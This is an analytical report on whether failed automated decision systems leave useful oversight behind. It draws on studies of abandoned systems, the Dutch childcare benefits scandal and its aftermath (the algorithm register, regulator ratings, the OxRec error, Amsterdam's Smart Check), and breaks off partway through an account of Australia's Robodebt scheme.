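# Do failed AI deployments leave behind useful oversight?

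## Failed systems, and what counts as oversight left behind

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them, using anything from fixed rules to machine learning. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick out claims that look fraudulent, police forces to forecast crime, hospitals to flag patients whose condition may worsen, and lenders to decide who gets credit. Some of these systems have wrongly accused people of fraud or cut the care that disabled people depended on. Others never predicted well. Many organisations have since withdrawn or restricted their systems, and researchers have studied the failures far more closely than what happened afterwards.

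There are two accounts of what failed AI deployments leave behind. In the first, a scandal or lawsuit shows an institution what can go wrong, and the institution hires auditors, tightens its data rules and starts keeping records, so it catches the next bad system sooner. In the second, failure mostly does damage: the public stops trusting the institution, managers adopt rules that look like oversight but change nothing, and the staff who used to do the work by hand have lost the skill. Both can be true of the same agency. The balance between them matters for more capable AI because regulators and agencies will face it with whatever rules, skills and public trust the earlier failures left them.

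### Terms

A failed deployment is a system that an organisation put to real use, or piloted on real cases, and that proved unlawful, harmful or ineffective, whether or not anyone withdrew it. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop developing or using a system. It doesn't always follow a failure, since a company may drop a sound product because it costs too much.

Oversight infrastructure is the lasting means of checking automated systems. It comes in four kinds, and *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) gives real examples of three.

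- An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by people who did not build it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing program it was trying out, and then decided against the program.
- Data governance is the rules, and the people enforcing them, on who may use which data for what purpose. Campaigners in France stopped a use of facial recognition by showing that it broke the GDPR, the European data protection law.
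- An incident record is a stored account of a system's failure that others can search and learn from. The AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies to which anyone can contribute, holds more than two thousand.
- Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, money, staff and skills with which a public body can examine systems and compel changes. Canadian privacy commissioners jointly investigated Clearview AI, a company that sold facial recognition to police, and in 2020 it told them it would stop offering the service in Canada.

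The Canadian commissioners had their powers before Clearview arrived, so their success is evidence that oversight can work, but not that a failure produced it. Oversight counts as left behind only if a failed deployment created it, expanded it or changed how it operates.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab investigated why governments were pausing or cancelling automated systems. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and campaign groups in several countries for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, partly because the team could read the languages. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and studied 12 in depth with the help of 23 interviews.

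Agencies had stopped 31 of the 61 after putting them to use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on police use of facial recognition. By the definition above, a system that nobody used is not a failed deployment, so only about 40 of the 61 could qualify. However, Redden and colleagues warn that some of the police forces under a ban may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers, so some of the bans may also count.

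The reasons overlap, because the team recorded every factor that seemed to have played a part.

| Factor in the decision to stop | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern over privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
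| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the product | 3 |

Half the cancellations involved officials who doubted that the system worked (top row), which gives some support to the idea that institutions learn. But once a system was in use, outsiders usually had to push for it to be stopped. Of the 31 stopped at that stage, 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had drawn investigative or critical press coverage. The team acknowledges that its coding relied on desk research and that it could seldom prove that a newspaper story caused a decision rather than merely preceding it.

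The list is weighted towards policing and law, which account for 32 systems. Another 12 were in welfare and benefit fraud, 5 in child protection, 4 in education, 3 in immigration and 2 in finance, with one each in border control, smart cities and health. Because the study covers public services, it offers almost nothing on credit or medicine, and the evidence for those sectors has to come from investigations of single companies and products. The policing figure should also be discounted somewhat, because 17 of the 32 concern facial recognition, counting the agencies that gave it up and Clearview's exit from Canada.

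Timing is a bigger handicap in judging what failures leave behind. Several of the systems in the 12 case studies stopped only in 2019 or 2020, and the search ended in September 2020, too early to see whether a new audit office or data rule would last. The evidence the team did find was not encouraging. Most of the government bodies they studied published no algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems they use. One of the team's ten recommendations is that anyone introducing a system should publicly explain how it deals with earlier failures of the same kind, which suggests that agencies were not routinely doing so.

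### Withdrawals that nobody records

A list assembled from news stories and experts' memories will miss the withdrawals that drew little attention. Recent work gives some idea of how much these differ from the ones that drew more.

For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository as of October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records the organisation's response, and found 143 entries. They excluded 52 of these, either because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only updated the system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, under 5 percent of the database, of which 77 were dropped after deployment. Ethical concerns, mostly about bias or privacy, played a part in 81 cases, and a shortage of money, skills or computing power in only 4.

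The two researchers also surveyed practitioners and found the reverse pattern. Twenty-eight people who work on AI systems described 12 that their organisations had abandoned and 5 more that they thought should have been abandoned. Technical problems during development were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, scarce resources in 9 and ethical concerns in 3. Many of the abandoned projects had never reached users. Most respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to continue building. The survey was small and recruited volunteers through professional networks, so it cannot show how common quiet abandonment is. Still, the contrast with the database is hard to attribute to chance, and it is to be expected, since a project abandoned for lack of data gives journalists nothing to report.

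This selection problem probably makes the record overstate how often failed deployments leave oversight behind. The pressure that gets a failure into the newspapers also produces inquiries, settlements and new rules, so the best-documented failures are the ones most likely to have left some oversight behind. A hospital that lets a useless model lapse when the contract ends may leave none. The record also misses some good oversight, because an internal check that stops a bad system before launch causes no scandal and isn't entered in any database. This gap hides less of the oversight that grew out of failed deployments, because a system stopped before launch was never deployed.

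*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) found that relatively few owners of abandoned systems had publicly explained why they stopped, which adds to the gap.

### What remains after a system goes

Johnson and colleagues examined 40 systems that critics wanted gone, 24 of which had been abandoned in at least one place. (They use "algorithm abandonment" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a decision to stop using a system because of actual or possible harm.) Their cases tend to go through six phases, though often out of order. In five of them, critics discover that a system exists or does harm, they diagnose the problem by testing the system or asking for documents, they spread their findings, they argue with the owner in public, and the owner or a court reaches a decision. To diagnose the problem in Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked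 with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would treat 1,200 patients.

The sixth phase, which Johnson and colleagues call "death", is the one that bears on oversight. In most cases where an owner dropped a system already in use, they found no sign that the owner had reviewed past decisions. Employers did not look again at rejected résumés, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Compensation was rare and uneven. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. The algorithm's supplier did not contribute to the payment. When a city cancelled a contract, the vendor often went on selling the product elsewhere. These cases also lend some support to the idea of lost skills, since officials had to scramble to train human assessors again after courts ruled benefit algorithms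 unlawful.

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly how a withdrawn system can go on shaping decisions. It draws on interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about the British A-level exams of 2020, which the exam boards cancelled because of the pandemic. Teachers had to estimate each student's grade and rank all students in the subject without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using the school's past results. Students around the world protested when the results came out on 11 August, and six days later the Cambridge board scrapped the adjusted grades and promised that nobody would receive less than the teacher's estimate.

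The teachers' estimates stayed as they were. The algorithm could not run with tied ranks, so teachers had been required to rank without ties, and the ranking had influenced the grades they gave. All 14 teachers said they would have graded differently without the forced ranking. This is an example of what Ehsan and colleagues call the "algorithmic imprint", the effects of a system on data, working practices and people that outlast its use.

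The case demonstrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of its size, because the interviewers had explained the imprint idea to the teachers before asking about it, and nobody calculated how many grades the ranking had changed. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, return to the same events and argue that neither switching a system off nor reversing its decisions is enough to repair the harm. They ask for apologies, compensation, named responsibility and assurances that the harm will not recur, though only the assurances require anything like lasting oversight.

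*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) extends the idea from individual decisions to whole institutions. It defines "AI debris" as what an AI system leaves in an organisation after its active use, and divides this into six types, each with a question an auditor could try to answer from evidence.

| Type of debris | What stays behind | Test question, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Do outsiders doubt it even if the system never affected them? |
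| Accountability | Repair work that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for it today? |
| Capability | Lost skill and judgement | Could staff do the old task competently without the system? |
| Data | Records carrying the system's labels | Do current files still hold its classifications? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume outputs that no longer arrive? |
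| Equity | Harm without remedy | Are particular people still bearing the effects of past decisions? |

The risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations for procedures to phase out AI systems safely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces that provision. Frimpong therefore overstates the problem in saying that governance frameworks treat withdrawal as little more than a technical shutdown. Organisations may not follow the provision, however, and Frimpong is more persuasive on why. A full account of an organisation's own failure is useful evidence for anyone who sues it, so few will write one unless a regulator or a large customer insists and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly.

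The evidence for the six types is thin, as Frimpong acknowledges. One of the two illustrative cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed from 2014 and abandoned because it marked down women. Reporters established why Amazon stopped, but nobody outside the company has shown how the company's hiring changed afterwards, so any claim that the tool still influences recruiters is an inference. The other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, was the subject of official inquiries and is much better documented.

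Another problem with using this research to choose between the two accounts is that it leans towards the pessimistic one partly because of what researchers set out to find. All six of Frimpong's types are forms of damage, and Ehsan and colleagues were looking for harm that persists. Neither framework has a category for a useful remnant, such as a data protection team that a ministry set up after a scandal and kept. Chappidi and Singh leave the wider effects of removing a system to future work. If a ranking rule can stay in use after its algorithm is withdrawn, so can an audit routine, but researchers would have to check case by case whether one has.

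### Four questions for each case

Frimpong uses "paper compliance" to describe organisations that have the documents and forms of oversight but lack the capacity or clear responsibility to act on them. Four questions help distinguish this from working oversight, whether in a tax office, a hospital or a bank.

1. Does the arrangement still exist, with staff and money?
2. Is anyone bound by it?
3. Has anyone used it on another system?
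4. Has it found or stopped a fault?

The first question rules out mere announcements. A register that no official has time to update soon lists systems the agency has stopped using and omits current ones. The second question is who must comply, and for how much of their activity. The Arkansas settlement cost the state money but imposed nothing on the vendor, and a city's ban on facial recognition does not bind the police in the next city.

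The third question distinguishes fixing one system from changing how others are handled. Baden-Württemberg's outside review helped the state make a good decision about one policing program, but it would count as lasting oversight only if the state then had other programs reviewed the same way.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer and the most important. If a check resulted at least partly from the earlier failure, finding a fault is direct evidence that the check works. A lack of reported faults is harder to interpret, because an audit office may be overseeing sound systems or may not have looked. Only a record of which systems it examined, and how, can show which is true.

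## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them from minority backgrounds, of defrauding the childcare benefit scheme and demanded large sums back. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By May 2026 the state had spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026). The government now expects to miss its target of finishing payments to parents by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), and a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

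An algorithm had helped officials choose whom to check, and much of what the state set up afterwards oversees algorithms. How well this oversight addresses the scandal depends on how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

### How the model picked applications

The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was part of the tax authority when it developed the model. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's study of what happened to the people the model selected, describes how the model worked. From April 2013 to November 2019, officials ran it every month, just before paying out rent and childcare benefits. It gave each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score based on several weighted indicators. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores by hand against the legal conditions. The decision about entitlement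 was always made by staff. During the check, new applicants received nothing, and people who had requested a change kept receiving the old amount.

The model used nationality as one of its indicators. In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority's managers shut the model down permanently that month because it did not comply with the GDPR, and the AP fined the tax authority in December 2021.

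Removing nationality would not have made the model fair, because an analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN" ("age-citizen service number"), also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. It also found that officials treated a high score as a sign of fraud, although they had built the model to find applications likely to contain mistakes, which could leave people with large debts.

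### The algorithm's share of the harm

The agency's figures suggest that this model, at least, had a smaller role in identifying supposed fraudsters than the "central role" that DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) attributes to algorithms. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit, from just over 80,000 people. Only about 5,500 of those people are recognised victims of the scandal. Since the victims number in the tens of thousands, most of them must have come under investigation some other way. The figures don't cover officials' use of the risk scores for purposes other than the monthly selection. The accounting firm PwC examined the use of the scores in joint work with other bodies and found in 2023 that it had not led directly to cuts in benefits.

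The agency then asked whether staff had treated people more harshly when the model had picked them. Its reviewers read the files of 1,200 applications selected by the model and 1,200 from other checks. In the childcare cases, the comparison group was parents who received large benefits, whom the agency also considered risky. When parents gave no reply or an incomplete one to a request for information, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of 197 comparison cases. In the other cases, they reduced or stopped the benefit without a reminder. The reviewers found no sign that people selected by the model had been worse off.

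The agency ran this investigation itself, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable, and the reviewers did not judge whether anyone should have been selected or whether the cuts were right. Still, the reminder figures are hard to dismiss. They reflect badly on the whole agency, because even in the better-treated group, more than two-thirds of parents got no second letter.

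The law made such treatment much more damaging. As officials applied it at the time, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit. In December 2021 the government told parliament that people with high scores had been more likely to face a large correction because officials had applied the rules too strictly. The model was therefore responsible for discrimination in who was checked, but most of the financial ruin came from how officials then treated parents, including those the model had never selected.

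A bias test in 2013 might have caught the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the repayment rules. The same limit applies to most of the arrangements that follow.

### The algorithm register

The government launched a public algorithm register on 21 December 2022, according to *Algorithms*, Digital Government's overview of the state's own policy. Organisations write their own entries to a common standard. Entries have fields for the system's purpose, its advantages and drawbacks, the part humans play, the legal basis, the data, the technical design and any impact assessments.

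Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025) sets out the four categories ministries use to sort their algorithms. Category A covers systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and B covers other algorithms that affect people or organisations. C covers algorithms worth publishing for other reasons, and D covers those that are exempt. Most of the work so far has been on category B. The finance ministry had no category A algorithms in the tax authority, customs or the benefits agency.

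In October 2024 the Court of Audit, the national audit office, found that central government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had listed just 5 percent of them in the Algorithm Register. About half had not had a proper risk assessment. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions from 471 affiliated organisations in July 2025, and 1,450 from 513 in early June 2026.

These numbers do not show how the 5 percent has changed, because the Court counted AI systems in central government, while the register also includes simpler algorithms and those of municipalities. The register can also list one system more than once. The same reoffending tool appears three times because three probation organisations use it. The government had promised parliament to register at least its high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025. Organisations added 306 descriptions between July 2025 and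 January 2026, but growth then slowed, with 110 added over the next five months. Coverage among municipalities is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions by June 2026, while Gouda and Amstelveen had not yet joined.

Registration remains largely voluntary. In *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren* (2025), a letter to parliament, the interior ministry's digital affairs department (Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie) says the ministry "encourages" public bodies to publish. Parliament has asked specifically for risk-selection algorithms, the kind at issue in the scandal, to be published. The letter allows an agency to leave out such an algorithm, or some of its indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection, but the agency must be able to justify the omission.

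The entries that organisations do publish often lack detail. The Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal auditor, examined 37 entries from ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported the results. Officials nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly. Under "considerations" they listed almost only advantages, and in two-thirds of the entries they left the impact assessment field empty. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Half of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot.

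The audit is a reason for some optimism, since the government's own chief information officer commissioned it and the government published it. The register has also lasted and covers hundreds of organisations. But its entries are mostly descriptions by the people who run the systems. A citizen can use them to find out that a system exists and ask questions about it, though they are much less useful for judging whether it works properly.

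### The regulator and its scorecard

In January 2023 the AP also became the national algorithm regulator. A new department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, tracks the effects of algorithms and AI on fundamental rights, helps other regulators work together, and reports on the risks about twice a year. The AP could already investigate and fine organisations that break privacy law. The new department mainly adds an overview that no single regulator had before.

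Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' reports include a scorecard with four possible ratings: "on course", "needs attention", "needs increased attention" and "insufficient progress". The ratings below come from *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) and *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

| Area | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and transparency | Needs increased attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
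| Seeing incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and auditing | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention |

The AP's rating for registration fell even though the register was growing. The rating covers the whole country, including companies, and the AP considers public bodies to be among the more open organisations. The AP objects that hardly anyone has to register, so the public can look up only a selection of the algorithms in use. It wants the government to make registration compulsory for public bodies soon.

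The AP found that many incidents stay hidden, that organisations learn too little from those that come to light, and that they are not preparing well enough for upcoming legal duties to report them. This is striking because the Netherlands has spent billions repairing the harm from one such incident. The benefits scandal led to several institutions for describing algorithms, but agencies still have no routine way to learn from one another's mistakes.

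The AP has a stake in these ratings, since it argues in the same report for more investment in regulators. The government is instead cutting the AP's budget to €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026), published on the trade site Computable. The AP's workload is rising, with more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy violations in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before, according to *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Monterie, 2026). A cut of about 5 percent will not close the algorithm department, but it suggests that the scandal no longer protects the regulator's budget five years after the cabinet fell.

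### The Algorithm Framework and the Court of Audit

The Algorithm Framework (Algoritmekader) is a guide for public bodies to the laws that apply to algorithms and the tools for following them, arranged by stage from design to withdrawal. An official who wants to introduce a risk model should be able to look up what the GDPR requires, which impact assessment to do and when to do it.

In practice few officials have done so. The Auditdienst Rijk looked at eight national bodies, including the tax authority, and found that the framework was largely unknown at six. The staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complicated. Only three of the eight bodies could largely show that the algorithm under review complied with the GDPR, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Gemeente.nu also reported that the framework deals mainly with AI and less with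 other algorithms, such as automated risk selection, which is a strange gap in guidance that followed a scandal about risk selection. The auditors proposed a decision tree that would show each organisation only the requirements that apply to its type of algorithm.

This is close to what Frimpong calls paper compliance, though a little-known guide is easier to fix than a dishonest one. One of the bodies the Auditdienst Rijk studied for its report on the register already had a better method, which was to assign responsibility for each algorithm separately rather than for the organisation as a whole. This takes more effort but makes it clear whom to ask.

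The Court of Audit works outside the government and can choose what to examine. It published a framework for assessing public algorithms and made them the main subject of a report in 2021. In 2024 it counted AI systems and gave parliament the figure of 5 percent, and in 2025 it examined individual risk models. The Court existed long before the scandal, and it is unclear from the sources how much of this work the scandal prompted. But the Court can find much more than the register offers, as its work on the benefits agency shows.

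### The same two agencies, several years on

If the scandal left useful oversight anywhere, it should be at the agencies that caused it. The record there is poor.

By June 2025 the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, had published 5 algorithms in the register. It still had 21 groups of category B algorithms to publish, and it had 20 algorithms in category C. It planned to publish 11 of the category B groups during 2025 and the rest in 2026. The Ministerie van Financiën blamed the delay on new algorithms and a shortage of staff. Customs, under the same ministry, had already published all 48 of its category B algorithms. According to its information plan for 2026 to 2028, Dienst Toeslagen was still developing its own framework of safeguards for algorithms.

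One of the unregistered algorithms is called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"). The agency has used it since 2022 to find parents who may later have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can help them report changes in income or housing in time. The aim is to prevent the kind of debt that the scandal was about. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm.

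The Court of Audit nonetheless found serious flaws in May 2025. Advisers kept notes of their conversations with parents, and colleagues who investigate abuse could read them, so a parent who asked for help might be giving evidence to a fraud investigator. An outside audit thus found a data governance problem at the agency where one would most expect people to be alert to it. A year and a half later, on 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), drawing on *de Volkskrant*, reported that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it publicly.

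The agency has done better with the algorithms it uses to compensate victims. These have been in use since January 2021 and help determine who qualifies for the scheme. The Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme* entry, updated in June 2026, lists two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on human rights.

The tax authority, which the AP has fined several times, had a similar result in November 2026. It failed ten of the twelve points of privacy law that the AP checked, as Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) reported. It could not show that people had meaningful involvement in decisions that relied on algorithms, and was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. Both were main problems in the benefits scandal. The authority is improving, but slowly, and a spokesperson said it would take several more years to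 get data protection in order everywhere, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

Checking for discrimination has been legally difficult as well as slow. Testing whether a model selects people of one ethnic background too often requires data on ethnic background, and privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AP told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use this data for discrimination checks in exceptional cases. That answer came more than six years after the ruling on nationality.

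The November findings reflect badly on the tax authority but well on the AP. They show that the regulator can investigate a powerful agency and publish an unwelcome result. But the AP checked compliance with privacy law, using powers it had before the scandal, so the newer algorithm department does not deserve most of the credit.

### OxRec: a fault that lasted seven years

OxRec is a tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Researchers at Oxford University developed it from Swedish data, and the Dutch probation service has used it since 2018. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about a suspect or convict, and the software adds up the weighted answers to give a probability of reoffending and a risk category of low, medium or high. The officer compares this with their own judgement and writes a report for prosecutors and judges. The service used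 the tool about 44,000 times a year.

The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which made the risk look too high for people outside prison and too low for most prisoners. It also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the 0.571 in the published research. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security estimated that without these errors OxRec would have put people in a different category in about 21 percent of cases for general reoffending and 6 percent for violent reoffending. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary's letter to parliament, gives these figures. At the usual volume, 21 percent would be around 9,000 assessments a year.

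Nobody knows how many people received a different sentence or release date as a result. The state secretary told parliament that it is impossible to reconstruct what probation officers would have advised. Officers were free to disagree with the tool, but they may not often have felt able to. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) found that the probation service had told officers their own judgement was as reliable as "flipping a coin".

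In 2020 researchers had warned the justice ministry about a different problem, that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling, according to DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The probation service kept both neighbourhood and income in the tool. Its director said that it had taken the warning very seriously but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat both as relevant. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later said that organisations may not use such variables unless they can show why they are necessary and take extra precautions, and the inspectors found that the service had done neither.

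The Algorithm Register did not help. The ministry says its high-risk and other influential algorithms have been in the register since the end of 2025, but the inspectors had finished their research by then. The *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry was still a poor guide after officials last changed it on 16 February 2026, four days after the inspectors published their report. They listed the tool as "in development", although the service had been using it for more than seven years, and left the start date and impact assessment fields blank. They did not mention the swapped formulas or list neighbourhood or income among the data the tool used. They did state that it was based on scientific research and that a professional always made the final decision.

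A better entry would not have revealed the main fault either, because the service did not know that its software differed from the designers' formulas and would have described the formulas as intended. Finding the fault required comparing the software with the original research, which the inspectors did. They began with an inventory of the service's algorithms in January 2025, judged them against an assessment framework the inspectorate had published for this purpose, and then studied four risk tools in detail. DutchNews describes the inspection as part of a wider study of government algorithms that followed the childcare benefits scandal and a later one over student grants.

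This is the best evidence from the Netherlands that a failed deployment can leave behind oversight that works. An existing inspectorate changed what it looked for, applied the new method to a system in another sector, and found a serious fault that the system's owner had missed. The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. It plans to bring the tool back once it has checked all the software, and the inspectorate has asked for a progress report every six months.

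The delay is just as important, however. The fault persisted through the fall of the cabinet, the launch of the register and the first two years of the algorithm regulator. The inspectors blamed the service's weak supervision of its own tools. They recommended that it verify the software after every change, which is ordinary practice in software engineering and would be justified even without a scandal.

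### Smart Check: a model that Amsterdam dropped

The city of Amsterdam took a more careful approach with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer investigation. Its developers tested it for bias before using it, found that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, and adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in a different form, and the city dropped the project.

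Smart Check failed as a deployment, but the checks around it worked. The city had decided in advance to test for bias in a pilot before going further, and the pilot showed that a model can pass a bias test on old data and still treat new applicants unfairly. It is less clear how much of this care came from the benefits scandal. Some influence seems likely, because Amsterdam was developing a welfare fraud model in a country where a fraud model had just brought down a cabinet. But no national body forced the city to run the bias tests or to stop.

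### Whether the state should profile people at all

The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism thinks better checks are not enough. Parliament set it up in 2022 as part of the response to the scandal. In an interim report of 7 May 2026, it called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and restrict any further use. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, explained the reasons in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, where he is a professor.

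Ghebreab argued that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works. Agencies usually measure success by the number of fraudsters they catch, and leave out effects on fairness and trust in government. The known cases are probably a small part of the total, because citizens cannot see most of the systems. In one known case, the student grants agency DUO checked students with a migration background more often than other students, and the government set aside €61 million for repayments. The commission wants agencies to check random samples instead of profiling, or to check everyone where possible. If the government still wants to profile, it should first prove that its method is effective and does not discriminate.

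The government had defended automated risk selection six months earlier, in the letter from the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie. It argued that agencies have limited staff and that risk selection directs them to the files that most need attention. It said this lets agencies correct mistakes before people build up debts, and spares honest citizens unnecessary checks. It also argued that selection alone has no legal consequences, because an official decides what to do after the check and the citizen can object to that decision. The government accepted that it should be more open. An agency has to tell people when risk selection led to a check and then to a decision about them. But the government doubted whether every agency could explain why the model had picked a particular person.

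Much of this dispute depends on whether a model finds more errors per hundred checks than a random sample would, which agencies could test with data. If it does not, the government's argument about scarce staff fails and there is little to weigh against the risk of discrimination. The benefits agency's study provides little evidence that the childcare model did better than random selection. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the cases the model selected, but the study had no random sample to compare this with, and staff were applying rules that the government later admitted were too strict.

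The commission has the better argument on the burden of proof. An agency that wants to treat people differently because of a statistical profile should be able to show that doing so works, and the Dutch agencies have had more than ten years to do this. The commission's case for random checks is less complete. Ghebreab cited research that random sampling is at least as effective, but that could depend on the benefit and the type of error, and a welfare model differs from a customs one. A sensible first step would be for every agency that uses a risk model to check a random sample as well. The agency could then measure the model's accuracy fairly and see whether it was missing errors among people rated as low risk.

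The commission had more success with the discrimination test, a tool it designed itself. Over four group sessions, staff of a public body check their own procedures for places where they might treat people unfairly because of their background. Because the test covers procedures as well as software, it could in principle have identified the harsh practices that a check on the algorithm would have missed. Customs, the city of Arnhem and DUO tried it in 2024, and about 40 public bodies used it in the six months before May 2026.

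Parliament wanted all public service providers to use the test. On 19 May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make it compulsory, as DutchNews reported. He argued that the test was too new, that compulsion could weaken its effect, and that some organisations already had equivalents. The ministry will spend more than €4.3 million between 2026 and 2030 on training, coaches and encouragement.

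The worry about compulsion is reasonable, given how officials fill in the register when they feel they must. Civil servants who attend four sessions only because the law requires it may not speak honestly. But a voluntary test will mostly attract organisations that already take discrimination seriously, and the benefits agency would probably not have volunteered before 2019. From December 2027, European law will require some organisations to carry out a different test before they use high-risk AI (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). The commission had a four-year mandate and was due to deliver its final report on 8 June 2026.

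## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Dutch officials at least decided each case that their model selected. During much of the same period, Australia ran Robodebt, a welfare scheme in which software raised debts without anyone investigating first. It compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with tax office records, and demanded money back when the two did not match. Officials had been matching these records for years, but *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) explains that under Robodebt they no longer looked into the mismatches themselves.

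The software was much simpler than the Dutch model. It made no predictions about anyone, and its main fault was arithmetic.

### How averaging created false debts

Centrelink calculated benefits separately for each fortnight. A person who earned nothing in one fortnight could get the full amount for it, whatever they earned later in the year. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

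Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when they have no work. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (These are round numbers for illustration. All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) The person earns $19,500 over the year, which averages $750 a fortnight.

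| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $300 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayments add up to $3,900, although this person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is only reliable for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and the departments already held data showing that many recipients did not. The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that a debt was wrong.

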